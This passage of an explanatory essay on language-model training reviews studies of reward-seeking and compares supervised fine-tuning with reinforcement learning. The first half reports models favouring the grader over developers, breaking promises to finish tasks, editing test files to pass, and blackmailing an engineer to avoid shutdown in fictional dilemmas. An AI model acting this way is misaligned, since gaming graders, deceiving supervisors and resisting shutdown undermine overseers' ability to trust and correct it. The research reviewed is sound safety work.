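In CoinRun, the proxy was moving in a particular direction. For a language model, another possible proxy is a high score from the grader, the program or model that computes the reward. When the grader works properly, the behavior that earns a high score is also the intended behavior, so we cannot tell from ordinary training data which one the model has learned to pursue.

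Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that deep reinforcement learning will not make agents value reward for its own sake and above everything else. The essay is about policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the reward sets how strongly an update reinforces an action. The network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it. In Turner's view, reward shapes the computations that lead to actions, and those computations may concern coins, walls or the right-hand side of the screen. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

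The CoinRun agents support Turner's argument, since they ran past the coin that would have earned them reward. But a language model has already been trained on text about training, graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. It can predict what a grader will probably reward, and a policy that does this well would earn a high reward on many tasks.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. Asking the model, or describing a grader in the prompt, is unreliable because the model may recognise that it is being tested. In one example, a model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it expected its graders to reward that choice. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning each model on thousands of invented articles, memos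 and transcripts that described what various authorities wanted. The documents never showed an AI model acting on those wishes.

Their first attempts described only one authority at a time, and this did not work. A model that had learned that the grader preferred some coding style might adopt it because it assumed that users would like it too. The final method sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

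rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate of single quotes when users prefer them

A positive result means the model follows the grader more than the users. The choice of quotation marks doesn't affect whether the code works, so nothing else would explain the model's change.

The team first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it usually identified the right one. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still slightly favored the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to how that model was trained, but it shows that a single measurement can identify the wrong authority.

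### Results from a real training run

Højmark and colleagues then tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' preference for the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and invented European laws grew during training in each case. Preferences between those other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's wishes.

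The researchers also applied the method to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then finish the job only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
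|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break its promise, and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late version. When leadership wanted the task finished (last column), the late version still mostly kept its promise, so its honesty depended on who wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

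The 87% is close to the late version's rate before the researchers trained it on any documents, so the documents did not make this model dishonest. The larger change was the fall to 9% when the model believed that honesty would earn reward.

Højmark and colleagues note that all the evidence for growth over time comes from one training run, and that the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. They also note that the tasks were mostly short and that the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. If some documents were more convincing than others, that could favour one authority, but it would not explain why the same documents had more effect on later versions. The researchers also considered whether later versions simply absorbed the documents better, and found that this did not adequately explain the results.

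Other evidence supports this. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, pushing the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This would not have happened if the representation had no influence on the model's actions.

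These results show that at least one training run made a model more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted, even against the stated wishes of its developers. This contradicts a conclusion some readers might draw from Turner, that developers need not worry about models aiming at the reward. It does not refute Turner's claim in its strict form, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking to the degree that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whatever the reason. A model that pleased the grader only to avoid modification would count, although it did not value reward for its own sake.

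### When learned hacking spreads

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests might learn only that trick or something more general. Højmark and colleagues tested which had happened in two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained them on coding tasks, rewarding them only for passing tests, and both had learned to edit the test files.

| Model | Average preference for the grader before this training | After it |
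|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The figures are percentage-point differences in how often the models built lists in one particular way in short Python tasks. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had learned more than a single trick. The effect was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, and on the promise-breaking task it was absent or reversed for some authorities. Both models had also trained specifically on tasks where cheating was rewarded, so the size of the effect does not show what would happen in training where opportunities to cheat are rare.

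Reward hacking may also lead to other kinds of misconduct. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, as evidence that rewarding a model for overt hacks can increase misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. One suggested reason is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly. Inoculation prompting, a partial remedy, permits the hack in the training instructions so that the model does not learn to see hacking as defying its developers. But later work found that the unwanted behaviour can still appear in some contexts.

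### Training a model on reasons

A model trained by reward can misbehave for reasons other than the reward. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, revisited an earlier study in which models from several companies took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases in one version of the test. The Anthropic team considered whether rewards in later training had accidentally encouraged such behaviour, or whether the model had picked it up in pretraining and later training had failed to remove it. They came to favour the second explanation. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic as mainly blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation."

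The team then compared ways of training the behaviour out of older Claude models. According to a summary, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses to dilemmas like those in the test reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%, and adding the ethical reasoning behind each response reduced it to 3%.

Another training set was much less like the test. In it, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, rather than facing one itself. Three million tokens of this advice improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. Training on scenarios close to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, much as the agents described earlier mastered their training levels and little else. Training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving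 well, also helped.

Anthropic's shorter post of the same name reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. This is weaker evidence for any one method than the direct comparisons, because successive models differ in many ways. A perfect score also does not show why a model behaves well. The model may care about the people in the story, or it may recognise the test and expect good conduct to score highly. The method of Højmark and colleagues could help to distinguish these explanations by testing whether the model still behaves well when it believes that the grader wants something else.

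What a model learned before fine-tuning can also determine how it generalises. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on invented documents discussing a specification of how a model should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. The examples fitted more than one set of values, just as the yellow line fitted both "go to yellow things" and "go to lines", and the earlier documents influenced which set the model adopted.

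## Choosing between demonstrations and rewards for language models

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. First, pretraining gives the model language, knowledge and most of its underlying skills. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches it to follow instructions and answer in a usable form. If the SFT examples contain worked reasoning, the model also learns to reason at length. Finally, reinforcement learning (RL) improves its results on tasks that can be scored.

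SFT usually comes before RL because a program can't reward an answer it can't find in the response. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues tried to train Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game by RL alone. The model wrote long, rambling responses, and every run failed to improve. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did learn by RL straight after pretraining, and Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to the base model. A model therefore needs less SFT the more often it already produces answers that a program can score.

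Beyond that minimum, a developer can put more effort into demonstrations or into rewards. The title of Chu and colleagues' paper became a slogan for the view that the extra effort should go into rewards.

### The card game and the street directions

In the card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In a second task, the model followed written directions through real streets. It gave its moves as compass directions in training and as "left" or "right" in the test.

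Chu and colleagues started with a short period of SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using equal compute. They also tested changes in the visual input, such as red cards after training on black ones.

| Change in the test | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| "Left" and "right" replace compass directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
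| Red cards replace black ones | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Routes in new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The second row gives the share of correct steps, not of completed routes. RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one, but the gains from RL varied widely. On the changed card rule, RL gained only 3.5 points. Much of that gain seems to come from letting the model revise its answers after a program checked them. In a separate comparison at equal compute, RL gained 6.0 points on the changed rule with ten checks per problem and 0.5 points with one.

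RL also failed to repair a model that had received too much SFT. When RL started from such a checkpoint, the model kept applying the training rule regardless of the prompt.

### What the supervised models had memorised

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is suspicious, because a model that had only become worse at finding its way would still get some turns right. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) found a simpler explanation using the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

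Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". It then solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none in which the prompt specified numbers or letters as the commands instead. To find out why, the researchers changed the test so that the prompt specified numbers but the program accepted only the original words. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still plan. The instructions had been identical in every training example and had therefore never helped to predict the answer, so the model had learned to ignore them.

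As a remedy, Lin and colleagues varied the instructions by replacing the four commands in each training example with random words and explaining them in the prompt. They also tried demonstrations that included written reasoning.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary puzzles | Letters as commands | Random symbols as commands | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 0% | 35% | 19% |
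| SFT on answers, varied commands | 91% | 92% | 84% | 33% | 9% |
| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 73% | 22% | 57% | 28% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 97% | 100% | 58% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 76% | 55% | 36% | 10% |

Varied commands solved the problem of new instructions, and reasoning helped with harder puzzles. But the fixed prompt only partly explains the results in Chu and colleagues' card game. On their exact rule change, varied prompts alone raised Qwen's success rate from 6% to 7%, probably because training included no numbers above 10. Reasoning without varied prompts raised it to 86%, compared with 80% for RL.

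The comparison is somewhat generous to SFT. Lin and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each method by its average score on the tests themselves. The Llama model they trained with RL solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, so beating it is weak evidence for SFT. The reasoning demonstrations came from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained on each task with RL.

### Longer training and better examples

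Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that some studies had stopped SFT too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, verified solutions and tested it on other subjects. After one pass through the data, the model had improved greatly at mathematics but little at science or coding, and had become worse at following instructions. Over eight passes, scores outside mathematics typically fell at first, then recovered and rose above their starting level. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions ended at 63.3%, up from 44.1%.

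The result depended on the data and the model. Training on a set of lower-quality solutions reduced the coding score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised the science score to 53.0%, which suggests that habits such as checking and backtracking carry over between subjects. Weaker models trained on the same long solutions gained little and seemed to copy the solutions' length more than their method.

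Training improved the model's reasoning but made it less safe. The trained model sometimes used its reasoning to justify answering harmful requests, for example by deciding that the answer was "for educational purposes". Safety declined much more when the training examples included long reasoning than when they contained only the final explanations.

These experiments varied the supervised training, so they show that SFT can generalise rather than that it matches RL.

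### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Hou and colleagues compared RL and SFT directly by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. RL raised the model's average score on 12 tests of other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct response per problem did worse. But during RL the model generated eight responses per problem, so it learned from far more text.

To remove this advantage, they built SFT data sets with about 138,000 responses, the same number RL had used. Like the RL data, these contained 39,623 correct and 98,641 wrong responses. Training on the wrong responses improved the scores further, perhaps because many of them contain correct steps.

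| Source of the SFT responses | One correct response per problem | About 138,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With enough data of the right kind, SFT matched RL. The mixture's lead of 0.6 points is about one standard error, too small to show that it beat RL. Results were similar with a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, where the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

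The source of the data mattered at least as much as the amount. With 138,000 responses from the stronger model alone, SFT achieved only 2.9 of the 10 points that RL gained. The experiment shows that the benefit of RL lies largely in the responses it produces, and that an ordinary supervised loss can transfer that benefit to another copy of the model. It does not show that a developer could have skipped RL, because the successful data came wholly or mostly from a model already trained with RL.

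Hou and colleagues got lower scores when they repeated a smaller set of responses to use about the same compute, so extra computation does not explain the improvement. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, got better results from eight passes over 2,500 examples than from one pass over 20,000. Their examples were long solutions from a stronger model, and such solutions may take several passes to learn. When they kept the number of passes at eight, they also found that more examples helped.

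About four fifths of the 10-point gain comes from three of the 12 tests. One of these, MMLU-Pro, offers up to ten options per question, so guessing should score about 10%. The base model scored 9.2%, and the model trained on the smaller Qwen3-14B data set scored 1.1%. A score so far below chance probably means that the test program could not read many of the answers. Part of the gain may therefore come from better answer formatting rather than better reasoning.

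SFT does not always match RL. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour on one task and tested them on others. On average, every method that included SFT scored worse than the untrained model, while every method that used only RL scored better. Adding RL after SFT did not fully reverse the decline.

### Why RL forgets less

Training on a new task can damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. With RL, the models learned the new task and kept nearly all their old skills. With SFT, they reached similar scores on the new task only by losing some of those skills.

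The proposed explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and RL finds one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 30% of the time, correctly in style B 10% of the time, and wrongly 60% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio between the styles, the model ends up with 75% A and 25% B. Its KL divergence from the original model π₀ is then

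0.75 log(0.75/0.30) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.10) = log 2.5 = 0.92

If the demonstrations all use style B, SFT pushes the model towards using B 100% of the time, where its divergence from the original model is log(1/0.10) = 2.30. Both models are always right, but the SFT model has diverged much more.

The same holds for any number of correct answers. Let P be the original model's chance of being right, and let q\* be its distribution over answers after removing the wrong ones. For any policy q that gives only right answers,

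KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ q\*) + log(1/P)

The last term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only when q equals q\*. So q\* is the closest perfect policy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for pass/fail rewards and under suitable conditions, policy gradient training converges to the closest perfect policy that the model can represent. One condition is that if the model can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them. A neural network may not meet this condition.

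"RL's Razor" tested whether distance from the original model predicts forgetting, using a network small enough to train hundreds of times. The network learned to recognise clothes and to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, then continued training on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different solutions could get a perfect score. The KL divergence between the original and retrained networks, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

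The best predictor was KL(π₀ ‖ π), but the theorem is about KL(π ‖ π₀), which can have a different value. The difference matters little in the digit experiment, where KL(π ‖ π₀) explained 93% of the variance.

Two further experiments support the explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which digit labels would change the network least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. They also compared four training methods on science questions. The two that used the model's own fresh responses caused little forgetting, whether or not they penalised wrong answers, while the two that used other models' responses caused more. RL's advantage therefore comes from on-policy data, not from its use of failures.

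### How well distance predicts forgetting

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about on-policy data in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's gain on the task it trained on and its average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Training task | Gain, SFT | Loss elsewhere, SFT | Gain, RL | Loss elsewhere, RL |
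|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzle | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference to forgetting in most cases, so the penalty does not explain why RL preserves old skills. Plain REINFORCE also caused little forgetting, though this is weaker evidence because the model learned less of the new task.

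Chen and colleagues are less convinced that KL divergence determines forgetting. Across their smaller models, the correlation between the two was 0.52, which corresponds to KL accounting for about 27% of the variation. But this correlation pools three tasks with very different KL scales. The divergence reached 1,255 on the arithmetic puzzle and never exceeded 62 on the others. When calculated for each task from the paper's data, the correlation is 0.75 for following instructions and 0.90 for each of the other two tasks.

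Even these higher numbers mostly reflect the gap between RL and SFT, and each rests on six results. Chen and colleagues also compared two kinds of SFT, one on a larger model's responses and the other on correct responses that the original model wrote before training. In four of the six comparisons, the version with the larger KL divergence forgot less. KL divergence therefore separates RL from SFT well but is a poor guide to which kind of SFT forgets more.

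The results of SFT on the model's own early responses are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Correct responses sampled from the original model follow the distribution q\*, the perfect policy closest to that model, yet training on them still caused severe forgetting, in one case lowering the average score on other tasks by 34.6 points. The measured divergence was also large, so training had moved the model far from q\*, even though q\* was close to where the model started. Repeated training on a few saved responses per prompt, at a high learning rate, may have caused this.

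When Chen and colleagues generated new responses at the start of each pass and trained the model on the correct ones, it matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. This method takes less compute than generating data for every update, and it is close to plain REINFORCE with pass/fail rewards.

RL does not always prevent forgetting. In a simple simulation with bell-shaped distributions, Chen and colleagues found that a model trained with RL also began to forget when the new task was far from anything it already did.

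### Whether RL adds abilities

RL stays close to the original model, which raises the question of whether it can teach anything new. Researchers often investigate this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, and RL makes the model reliable on the easier one but stops it from ever solving the harder one.

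| | Problem 1, success per attempt | Problem 2, success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 50% | 2% | 26% | 86% |
| After RL | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often helps a language model solve more mathematics and coding problems when it gets one attempt at each (pass@1), but that with many attempts, such as 64, the base model solves as many or more. They concluded that RL makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones.

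*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why this might happen. In RL, a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. RL also makes the model's responses less varied, so some rare solutions disappear.

*What Broke & Why* reports the same crossover in Qwen3-14B and states flatly that RL "does not expand" what a model can do. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the fall may come from a single problem, which is weak evidence for such a general conclusion.

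Other researchers question what pass@k measures. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random has a 23% chance of getting the right one at least once in 256 attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. By that measure, RL did extend what the base model could do, as Hou and colleagues note in their review of the dispute.

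The total number of problems a model can solve can also fall while it learns to solve new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During RL, the model began to solve a fair number of them but stopped solving other problems that it could solve before. When training used only the hardest group of problems, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

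This is better evidence than the total, but 256 failures do not prove that the model couldn't solve a problem. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Some problems would therefore move into the solved group even if the untrained model just tried again, and a fair test has to subtract these problems.

The length of training and the type of task also matter. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review, describes longer RL runs that kept extending the range of problems models could solve on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, while gains levelled off on others.

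Studies of the networks' internal activity also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features whose link with reasoning was undetectable early in RL and clear by the end. This evidence doesn't establish its claim that RL built them "from scratch", because a link can exist but be too weak to detect. The two studies looked at different things, so both findings could be right.

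Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every possible response some tiny probability, so strictly speaking, RL only makes existing responses more likely. But for anyone using the model, a large enough increase is a new ability. For example, if RL raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2, the model before training would have had only a 0.26% chance of solving it in 256 attempts.

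On current evidence, standard RL mainly improves a model's reliability, but the model can also gain the ability to solve some problems and lose the ability to solve others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends listing the problems that the base model solved and the trained model no longer does. These losses matter most to developers who sample many answers and use a program to pick out a correct one.

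### Choosing a method

For most projects the practical choice is how to combine the two methods, and it depends on what the developer already has.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model almost never earns a reward | Demonstrations, then rewards | RL needs some successes to reinforce |
| Good examples exist, but nobody can score results reliably | Demonstrations | RL would exploit errors in the score |
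| A program can check results, and the model sometimes succeeds | Rewards, after brief SFT if the answer format is a problem | The model can improve on its own best attempts |
| An RL-trained version of a similar model exists | Demonstrations from that model | SFT can pass on much of the gain |
| Old skills must survive | RL, or SFT on fresh correct responses | On-policy data causes less forgetting |
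| Users will sample many answers and check them | RL, with pass@k measured throughout | RL can remove rare solutions |

Demonstrations should vary in every way that real inputs may vary, including the instructions, and should show the reasoning if the task needs any. Whichever method developers choose, they should test safety and unrelated skills as well as the target task.

Anyone who wants to know which method works better for a particular model has to compare them fairly. Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences that have nothing to do with the choice between labels and rewards. A fair comparison holds these equal:

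- the starting checkpoint, including any earlier SFT
- the problems and the variety of instructions
- the number of different responses, counting RL's failures
- whether the responses contain reasoning
- the total compute, including the cost of generating responses and of training any model that wrote them
- the effort spent on choosing settings and checkpoints, with the final tests kept out of that choice
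- the number of attempts and the feedback allowed in the test

A comparison of forgetting also needs models that have reached the same score on the new task, because a model that has learned little has usually had less opportunity to forget. The right source of training responses depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of the training algorithm should give both methods responses from the same model. A developer choosing between complete procedures should give each method the data that would really be available to it, and if SFT uses responses from an RL-trained model, its cost should include the RL run.
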